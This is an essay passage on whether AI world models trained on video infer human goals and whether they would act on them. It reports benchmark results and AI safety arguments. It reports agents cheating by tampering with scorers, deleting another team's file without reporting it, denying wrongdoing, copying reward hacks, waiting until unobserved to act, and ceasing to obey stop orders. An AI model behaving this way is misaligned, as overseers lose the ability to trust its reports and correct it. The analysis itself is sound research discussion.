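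A model of a person's habits and a model of their goals will usually predict the same behavior. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to change the scene so that the person's usual movements no longer lead to what they want.

| Change to the corridor | Habit model predicts | Goal model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle and the fridge swap places | She walks to where the kettle was | She walks to the kettle |
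| Somebody removes a chair that she always walked around | She still walks around the spot | She walks straight across |
| The phone rings as she reaches for the kettle | She does whatever usually follows a phone call | She comes back to the kettle afterwards |

People have habits, so the goal model's prediction won't always be correct, as with the woman who keeps walking around a puddle after it has dried. The tests are informative about the model because it has to make a definite prediction.

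### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Some of the experiments on infants had this structure, including Woodward's swapped toys and the jumping circle whose wall disappeared. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned them into a test for machines. The machine watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, seen from above, followed by one of two endings. In the swap test, for example, the shape goes to the same one of two objects in all eight videos, and that object stays in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places, and the shape goes either to its usual object or to the usual place, where the other object now is.

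Researchers measure a model's *surprise* as its prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what happened. In this benchmark, a model passes a pair of endings if its largest error is higher for the ending that makes less sense. Guessing would score 50%.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three kinds of network. One predicted the next frame of the video and never received any text, so it is a small example of the kind of system premise 3 is about. It trained on most of the 28,000 practice episodes, which taught it how the shapes, barriers and keys in this world behave.

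| What the network had to expect | Score of the video network |
|---|---|
| The shape follows its usual object to a new place | 47.6 |
| The preference belongs to this shape and not to a newcomer | 50.3 |
| The shape takes an efficient path after the obstacles change | 99.9 |
| Efficiency only from shapes that have been efficient before | 50.1 |
| The shape ignores the key when there is no barrier | 99.7 |
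| The shape ignores the key when a barrier is there but not in the way | 77.0 |
| The shape fetches the key only when a barrier blocks its object | 62.9 |

The simple rule that shapes take the shortest path to the nearest object accounts for most of the table, so the scores near 100 don't necessarily show an understanding of goals. In about 70% of the swap trials, the video network predicted that the shape would go to the closer object, whatever the shape had done in the eight earlier videos. It also predicted efficient paths for shapes that had wandered in all eight videos. The network had learned how shapes generally move, but not the goal of the individual shape in each trial.

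Another network, which copied the shapes' actions, scored 26.3% on the swap test. A score so far below chance means that it consistently predicted the shape would return to its usual place, as a habit model would.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the same kinds of video to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the wrong object after the swap. This happened in a first experiment with 24 infants and a second with 48, though the second result was only just statistically significant. The infants also looked longer when a shape that had moved efficiently took a needlessly long path. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the neural networks failed to capture what the infants knew.

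The comparison between infants and networks is less one-sided than it sounds. The infants showed no reliable difference on the newcomer test, or on a test in which the usual object was walled off and the shape had to go to the other one. However, they had only eight videos to get used to this odd world, while the networks had thousands of practice episodes. The infants also had 11 months of experience with people, and a fair test would give the networks something comparable.

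These networks are small and now several years old, and later ones have done better. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer, a more modern design, scored closer to infants, although an analysis of its errors was less encouraging. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) uses inverse planning, with preferences and efficient agents built into the model. Such a model provides little evidence about premise 3, because its programmers supplied the idea of a goal.

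Shu and colleagues published the AGENT benchmark in 2021 and checked it against adults' judgments. It tests whether a machine expects agents to pursue particular objects and to do so efficiently. Shu and colleagues also proposed a Bayesian inverse planner for it. Gandhi and colleagues note that networks that copy actions did better on AGENT than on their own similar benchmark. They attribute this to AGENT's training scenes being more like its test scenes, which lets a network do better without a general grasp of goals.

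### Newer models, most of which learned from text

A search of recent papers found no test of this kind on V-JEPA 2 or its successors. The nearest recent example tests models that learned from language. Treger and Ullman made 200 short videos of the object swap and showed them to 200 adults, who saw one each, and to eight commercial models that accept video. In half of the videos, a person or an animal walks to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushes something lifeless, such as a ball, toward one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. The correct picture shows the person or animal going to the same object in its new place, or the lifeless thing moving the same way as before.

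| Viewer | Correct about people and animals | Correct about pushed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |

The pushed objects are a valuable control because they test whether a model distinguishes things that have goals from things that don't. GPT-5.2 did well on people but didn't make this distinction clearly, since it also predicted that 42% of the balls would change direction and follow an object. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly predicted that everything would repeat its movement. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults on both people and objects. The companies have since released stronger models, so the individual scores are out of date. But the spread shows that training on a great deal of text didn't guarantee success on a task that infants of six to nine months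 manage about as well as adults. V-JEPA 2 can predict what cooks do, but that isn't enough to assume it would pass this test.

Researchers have run surprise tests on newer world models that learned without text, but those tests concern physics. In one test in *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, an agent is travelling to a goal when the experimenters either move it to a random position or change its color. The paper treats the jump as a violation of physics and the new color as a change in appearance only. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeats the test in the same world with an improved model, whose error was 7.5 times as high for the jump as for the new color, compared with 1.3 times for the original model. Since this world already contains an agent with a goal, the experimenters could easily have moved the goal to see whether the models predicted that the agent would follow. They would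 first have needed a version that doesn't receive the agent's actions as input, since a model that receives each action doesn't need to infer where the agent is heading.

### Attempts that fail

Interrupted and failed actions are a particularly good test of whether a video model represents goals, because the video never shows the goal being achieved. Toddlers who saw an adult try and fail to pull a dumbbell apart pulled it apart themselves, and a model that represents goals should predict that the adult will try again.

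Systems that infer intentions from video often exclude cases in which people deceive others or pursue goals they can't reach. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes video of a person, in a kitchen for example, proposes several possible goals in words, and then picks the one that best explains the behavior. It answered up to 80% of questions about people's intentions correctly, which matched human performance. But both of its stages are video-language models, so its results aren't evidence about learning without language. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person isn't deceiving anyone and can reach her goal. This removes the hardest part of the problem, because it makes what people do a reliable guide to what they want.

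In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs that generate video can produce sensible social behavior. They adapted 30 classic psychology experiments into short written prompts. One describes a woman who repeatedly reaches for a pen under a table without getting it, while a boy stands nearby. The prompt doesn't mention help, so the generator has to add it. Sora 2 Pro averaged 79.6%, Veo 3.1 averaged 72.4%, and the weakest of the eight generators averaged 27.6%. On the experiments about helping someone who can't reach something, Sora scored 62.2% and Veo 48.9%.

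The best generators may not have learned from video what people want, because their text instructions supply much of that information. The words "reaches for a pen" state the woman's goal, which a viewer of a silent film would have to infer. A generator could also have learned from captions that people in such descriptions tend to get help.

There is also reason to be cautious about the scores. Each video earns a point for each of five qualities, and one of these is just looking plausible. One generator was asked to show a man following a woman's gaze and instead showed the two of them chatting, but its video still got one point out of five. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the videos. Ten people who rated a sample of them ranked the generators similarly but were stricter about whether the social logic was right, so the scores for that quality, which is the one that matters here,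 may be too high.

Peng and colleagues also excluded half of the 30 experiments from their main results because current generators make clips too short to show them. The excluded experiments included Meltzoff's failed attempts, the difference between accidental and intended actions, and the story of Sally's marble. The main scores therefore don't cover cases in which the outcome differs from what someone intended.

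### What video has taught about physics

The case for learning from passive video is strongest in physics, where the evidence comes from models trained without captions. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested the first V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on pairs of videos that were identical except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model predicted the representation of the next few frames, and the researchers measured how far this was from the representation of the actual frames. The test used no labels or probe, so whatever it picked up must have come from the video.

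The error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% of pairs in two others. Untrained networks scored close to the 50% expected by chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of video also did better than chance. A model that predicts pixels did little better than the untrained networks, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from 2024 that accepts video. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports similar results for a different way of predicting hidden blocks, so the results don't depend on one training method.

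Garrido and colleagues therefore argue that a machine doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to acquire some understanding of physics. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that also learned physical concepts from video, but only because its design represented scenes as separate objects. If a system can learn physics by watching, it is more plausible that it can learn to understand goals that way too, which would count against the idea that it has to start with something like the infant's theory of rational action.

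The model did well at detecting that objects had vanished or changed shape, but no better than untrained networks at detecting that one solid object had passed through another or that a collision had an unrealistic outcome. Recognizing goals is closer to the tasks it failed, which concerned how things affect one another, because you can only recognize a goal from how a person's actions relate to the things around her.

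Video-trained models did worse on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes that include shadows, clutter and sometimes a moving camera. In one scene, the first V-JEPA's prediction error was no higher when a hidden ball failed to reappear than when it reappeared as expected. The model would have had to use information from almost 200 frames earlier to tell the two cases apart.

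In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues asked whether such models had been trained on the wrong videos. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children and compared it with three other models on the IntPhys 2 benchmark.

| Model | Training video | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, trained by Su and colleagues | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
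| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 (second-largest size) | More than 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

None of the models did much better than guessing, and training on thousands of times more video or on video from a child's point of view made no noticeable difference. Su and colleagues suggest that something besides visual data may be missing. Children might learn physics partly by comparing what they see with how they have just moved, but head-camera video doesn't record a child's decision to push a cup.

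This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that 472 hours is far less video than a child sees. All four models also learned by filling in hidden parts of short clips, so the problem could be that method rather than video itself. The test may also underestimate what the models learned. It compares the average error over a whole video, and Su and colleagues found that the errors for the possible and impossible versions followed nearly the same course, so small random differences could decide the result.

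The physics experiments' method of measuring surprise could also test for goals, since it requires no words. An experimenter could film a woman walking to her kettle several times, swap the kettle and the fridge, and compare V-JEPA 2's error when she walks to the kettle's new place with its error when she walks to the old one. The main difficulty would be memory. V-JEPA 2 trained on clips of at most 64 frames, and a model that loses track of a ball after 200 frames can't be expected to retain information about which appliance someone preferred eight videos earlier. A failure could mean either that the model doesn't represent goals or that it hasn't retained the evidence for this one. To tell which, the experimenter would have to show the preference and the swap within a single short clip or use a model with a longer memory.

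## Whether a system would act on the goals it infers

Suppose a video model passes every test of this kind and correctly predicts that the woman will be upset if a robot drives over her cat. Premise 4 is that a robot using the model would then avoid the cat. Better video does little to support this premise, because the robot may treat her distress as just another fact about the world, much as a con artist can understand what his victims want without trying to help them get it.

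### The argument over GPT-4

In 2023, AI researchers argued about how far GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, had closed this gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had warned for years that advanced AI would be hard to align, meaning hard to make pursue what people want. Matthew Barnett said that MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it had. He distinguished an AI that understands human values, but may not reveal what it understands, from one that people can ask how good or bad an outcome would be. In his view, MIRI had treated building the second kind as a hard problem, and GPT-4 nearly solved it because it judged everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person and usually did what people meant.

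Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought Barnett had missed the point, even though Barnett had not claimed that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes or that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky had always expected a very capable AI to predict people's judgments easily. He thought the difficulty was getting those judgments into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made this harder. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, noted that he had warned in an earlier paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. He also doubted that GPT-4's answers were in a form that anyone could safely give to a much more powerful planner.

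Both sides agreed that understanding human goals is different from caring about them, but disagreed about how much of the old problem had concerned something other than these two. Barnett had a point, since being able to ask a machine whether an outcome is acceptable helps an engineer. But that requires language, and nobody can ask V-JEPA 2 whether it is all right to drive over a cat. An engineer could train a small network to use V-JEPA 2's representations to score how much people would mind an outcome, but would first have to collect scores to train it on.

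Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that a system should learn to understand human goals more easily than to care about them. If a model predicts that the woman will go to the fridge and she goes to the kettle, the next few frames show the mistake and training corrects it. If a robot's objective omits the cat, no frame shows that as a mistake. A commenter replied that developers can also correct bad behavior by penalizing it in training. Chatbot developers do this, but someone has to decide what to penalize, whereas training can correct predictions using the video alone.

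### Agents that know the rule and break it

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but some still cheat often. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

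The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
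| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences in understanding probably don't explain most of this range. An agent that misreads a task will usually fail it, while tampering with the scorer requires some understanding of what the scorer is for. But an agent might delete another team's file because it never checked whether anyone needed it, so the figures alone don't show whether an agent didn't know what people wanted or didn't care.

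An experiment with explicit rules comes closer to testing whether a system would act on the goals it infers. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so stating limits clearly helps a lot, but some cheating continued even when the limits were stated. Four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the testing system itself. The milder instruction had mentioned only web searches.

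The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating and found it in all of them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to any wrongdoing. They may have been concealing it, or they may not have classed what they did as wrong.

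These results show that a system that understands a request doesn't necessarily honor it. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% suggests that developers can get a model to act on what it understands nearly all the time, at least in tests like these. The important question here is whether the same approach would work for a system without language.

### Why Byrnes expects the literal genie back

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that language models behave as well as they do because of how they learn, and that a different kind of AI would not. The argument goes like this:

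1. Language models get most of their abilities by imitation, which turns observed human behavior into their own.
2. A reinforcement learner treats the same observations as facts.
3. Its desires come instead from a reward function that somebody wrote in code.
4. It will therefore do what the code rewards, whatever the programmer meant.

When a language model trains on a text in which the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to output "a" in that position. Byrnes stresses how strange this is, since a person who hears a stranger speak learns what to expect from him but doesn't start saying his words. Byrnes illustrates how much imitation contributes with made-up figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might find the proof once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, a model trained on text once in a thousand, and a fully trained model 30% of the time. Training on text then accounts for 47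 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement. The model picks up human habits and desires along with the abilities, and since people who write kindly are seldom plotting to betray the reader, the model's kindness is mostly genuine.

For the second premise, Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. You learn that he wants ice cream, that queuing gets it for him, and that nobody minds. None of this makes you want to queue unless you already like ice cream. Knowing more about Ahmed's mind wouldn't change that, since hunters also think about what their prey is thinking without adopting its goals. Most people do feel some urge to join in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looks sad. Byrnes attributes this to innate human social drives, which a machine will lack unless somebody builds them in.

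If a system isn't built to act on the goals it infers, inferring them well can make its behavior worse. A reinforcement learner that watches the woman step around her cat learns that she cares about the cat and would probably stop a robot that drove at it. If the robot's reward depends only on making tea, her concern for the cat matters only because it predicts that she would intervene. The robot might therefore wait until she leaves the room before driving at the cat.

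The third premise brings back the problem of the literal-minded genie. Byrnes recalls a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The programmer's intention affected the program only as far as the code expressed it.

The argument is strongest for systems that learn only by reinforcement, and Byrnes forecasts that the most capable future AIs will be of that kind. Byrnes expects them to resemble the human brain and not to imitate in this direct way. Developers could instead keep imitation as the base, as they do with language models. Byrnes warns that the protection from imitation still weakens as later training selects more strongly for success by any means. The low cheating rates of the best models suggest that developers can limit the damage, but Byrnes worries more about AIs that behave well only until they have a chance to misbehave, which a cheating test might miss.

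Byrnes argues that if a network trained on examples of good and bad behavior supplies the reward, a strong enough learner will find behavior that the network wrongly approves. In the kitchen experiments with VIP, the reward learned from first-person video, a stronger search often did worse with the rewards VIP was compared against, which is a small case of this problem. Byrnes adds that a reward trained on examples of good and bad behavior can't easily separate "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught", because the two look alike to whoever labels the examples.

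Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He guesses that if human compassion comes from a reward function in the brain, the function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write out, and he is trying to work out what those lines are.

### Copying people from film

On this argument, language models are reassuring because they imitate people, and it doesn't matter that they do so in words. Film also shows people behaving well, such as by stepping around cats, holding doors and waiting their turn.

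Copying is harder from film than from text, though. A model that predicts text is already writing, because it observes and produces the same kind of thing. A model that predicts film can show the woman going around the cat, but a robot needs commands for its wheels, and someone has to record or guess those before behavioral cloning can begin.

The woman in the earlier calculation takes the detour on 98.2% of mornings when the cat is on the direct route. A system that cloned her behavior perfectly would take it equally often, without needing to represent her preference or care about it. For habits that appear in the film, premise 4 is therefore true almost by default, which is an advantage over a robot with a reward function for making tea.

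The clone also copies her lapses, so it runs into the cat about one morning in 55. An imperfect clone makes mistakes of its own as well. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the harm from these mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, because one wrong move takes the clone somewhere the demonstrator never went. If the robot drifts off course and gets a wheel onto the cat's tail, the film probably doesn't show what to do next.

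Imitation can also reproduce bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on 20,111 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These were language models responding to something they had just read, so the parallel with training on video is loose. Still, a wheeled robot trained to imitate people who move the cat with a foot will presumably move it with a wheel.

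A larger difference between film and text appears when a machine can do something people can't, and so has no human action to copy. Text includes people arguing about things no one has done yet, such as recording a whole street for ten years, and a model that imitates those people will produce their objections. Silent film shows very little of what people would refuse to do. Imitation from video would therefore provide some reassurance, but mainly about a robot with roughly human abilities doing ordinary chores.

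### A planner that aims at a photograph

A robot can also plan, using a world model to predict the results of its actions and an objective to choose among them. V-JEPA 2 only predicts. To let it act, Assran and colleagues froze the video model and trained a new predictor on top of it, using under 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the gripper's movements. The training data included failed attempts and contained no rewards or indication of what the arm was supposed to be doing. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), takes a camera view and a possible movement and predicts the representation of the next view.

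A user then supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the robot works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the photograph and the current camera view into lists of numbers.
2. The program draws 800 possible movements at random and predicts the outcome of each.
3. It scores each movement by how far the predicted outcome is from the photograph.
4. It draws new movements close to the best ones, and refines them in this way ten times.
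5. The arm makes the movement that results, the camera takes another look, and the process starts again.

The score in step 3 is:

distance(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here *a* is the movement, *s* is the gripper's position, *z* is the representation of the current view, P is the predictor, and z_g is the representation of the photograph. The calculation takes 16 seconds per movement. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, it took four minutes, and the robot using it never managed to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

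Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a behavioral cloning model whose training began with more than a million recorded robot runs. The table shows average success rates, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
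| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box to a position | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a good result for learning without text, and planning clearly beat copying on these tasks. However, people did some of the planning for the last two tasks by giving the robot three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps.

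Suppose a household robot tried to make the scene match a photograph as closely as possible, and the woman showed it a picture of her table with a full cup on it. As with rewards for matching the last frame of a video, nothing in this goal protects a cat outside the picture. A cat asleep on the table is worse off if it wasn't there when she took the picture, because the robot counts it as a difference from the goal. If the missing cup adds 10 to the distance and the cat adds 3, putting the cup down next to the cat leaves a distance of 3. Sweeping the cat onto the floor as well leaves zero, so the robot chooses that plan.

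V-JEPA 2's planner uses the model's predictions only to measure how closely an outcome would resemble the goal picture. If the picture included the cat, the planner would protect the cat, but it would protect yesterday's crumbs in the same way, because the score doesn't distinguish what the user cares about from what happened to be in the shot. Whatever the model has learned about people doesn't help. Even if it predicts that she will be horrified, her reaction affects the score only if her face is in the picture.

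Assran and colleagues acknowledge that pictures are an awkward way to give goals, and suggest connecting such models to language models so that people can use words. The instruction "Put the tea on the table" would leave out irrelevant details, such as the crumbs, but also things the person may care about, such as the cat.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, has proposed a remedy that keeps the planner. In a 2022 position paper, he described a machine that chooses actions by minimizing a cost, part of which its designers fix in advance and training can't alter. He has since called such built-in terms guardrail objectives. In the simplest version:

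total cost = distance from the goal + Σ wᵢ · gᵢ

Each gᵢ measures something the robot should avoid, and the weight wᵢ sets how much it counts. If disturbing an animal adds 6 to the penalty, sweeping the cat off the table has a total penalty of 6 and leaving it there has a total penalty of 3, so the robot leaves the cat where it is.

LeCun argues that a machine with this design obeys its guardrails by construction, because it can only search for low-cost plans. A chatbot has no guardrail term in the calculation that produces its next word, and a clever enough prompt can get it to ignore its instructions. The guardrails also address the worry behind premise 4. Anything an observer infers from people's behavior, such as how much the woman cares about her cat, can become another term in the cost, and the robot will then act on it.

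Somebody has to choose the terms, and a designer who didn't think of cats when writing the goal may not think of them when writing the guardrails. Terms inferred from film cover only the limits that film reveals. Byrnes predicts that the programmers of such a machine will come to an empty space in the code marked "reward function", and he says nobody knows what to put there. He sees it as good news that they can fill the space directly, whereas evolution had to shape people's drives by trial and error.

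Even with a well-chosen guardrail, the robot can't add 6 for disturbing an animal unless a network recognizes the disturbed animal in a predicted scene. A planner that tries thousands of plans will tend to find any for which the network misses the disturbance, such as one that ends with the cat out of view behind the sofa.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. At a weight of 6, the robot will disturb the cat whenever that brings it more than 6 units closer to its goal. If the weight is raised without limit, the robot can't move at all while there is any chance of a cat under the table. Whoever sets a fixed weight has to decide in advance cases that people normally settle by judgment.

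### An assistant that doesn't know the goal

A third kind of machine never receives a finished objective. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, also known as an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, who share one reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The reward depends on the situation *s*, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and weights θ that describe what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, revises these probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses the actions with the highest average reward under them. Inverse reward design applies a similar approach to a reward function that someone has already written.

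In this design, what the robot infers about the woman is its only guide to a good outcome, so premise 4 holds by construction. The robot also has a reason to find out more. In the usual case, the direct route has a penalty of 4, the detour has a penalty of 6, and disturbing the cat adds 6 if the woman minds. If the probability that she minds is *p*, driving on has an average penalty of 4 + 6*p*. Suppose the robot can also stop in front of the cat and look at the woman, for a penalty of 0.5, and that her reaction always reveals whether she minds. It will then take the detour if she does and the direct route if she doesn't, for an average penalty of 4.5 + 2*p*.

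| Detours it has seen her make | Probability that she minds | Drive on | Go around | Stop and look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | **4.06** | 6 | 4.52 |
| 1 | 8% | **4.48** | 6 | 4.66 |
| 2 | 41% | 6.46 | 6 | **5.32** |
| 3 | 85% | 9.10 | **6** | 6.20 |

The lowest cost in each row is in bold. The robot checks with her after two detours because an answer is by then worth more than the delay, not because anyone programmed it to check. It can check without words, as long as it can see her face.

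The person being watched has a reason to help the robot learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best demonstration for a robot that is learning may differ from the best way to do the task alone. Someone who knows the robot is watching might take a wider detour around the cat than necessary, to show the robot that it should keep away from the cat.

For years, researchers could solve these games only in very simple worlds, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025, took on a much larger world, a version of the building game Minecraft in which a player has a particular structure in mind and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help build it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, too many for any program to list. The assistant uses a neural network to predict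 the player's next actions and the rewards its own actions will earn, and it searches ahead with these predictions, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.

The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. When real people played with it, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. It received no written instructions, and its only input was the blocks and the player's actions on them. It inferred goals from behavior and then worked toward them, which makes it the best evidence for premise 4 in a system without language.

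The experiment provides more evidence about goals than about limits. Success in the game depends only on whether the right blocks end up in the right places, so nothing in it corresponds to the cat. The assistant also sees a grid of blocks instead of video, and the researchers supplied the form of the reward, typical buildings to learn from, and models of how players behave.

An assistance game can go wrong in those supplied parts, because the robot acts on its beliefs regardless of how it got them. In the first row of the table, it drives over the cat because its prior assigns a very low probability to anyone minding, but with a better prior it would have stopped to look.

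A wrong model of the person causes similar harm. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to her minding, and a 95% probability to her objecting if she does mind. It stops in front of the cat and hears no objection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she minds falls to under 5%, so the robot drives on. But she was on the phone with her back turned, so her silence was not evidence that she didn't mind.

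An assistant of this kind obeys an order to stop because the order is evidence about what the person wants. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the assistant can lose its reason to obey if its set of possible reward functions leaves out the true one, because the order may no longer count as evidence of anything that matters. For example, a robot with no term for cats in its reward functions could hear the woman shout and conclude that she wants her tea sooner. Yudkowsky makes the related objection that an assistant that has learned all it expects to learn has nothing more to gain from deferring to her, even if it has learned the wrong thing.

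Some researchers try to avoid inferring goals altogether. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant should instead increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. In the corridor, such a robot would keep out of her way and clear a fallen chair, since both let her reach more places. It wouldn't need to know whether she was going to the kettle or the fridge. Du and colleagues found that this could work better than inferring a goal when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list of possible goals.

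But the measure protects only what the woman can do, and she wants many other things protected too. She can reach the kettle just as easily after the robot has driven over the cat. The measure also leaves out everyone else unless the designer includes them. When the gym assistant took a stranger off the waiting list, the measure would have counted the extra class its user could attend but not the class the stranger lost.
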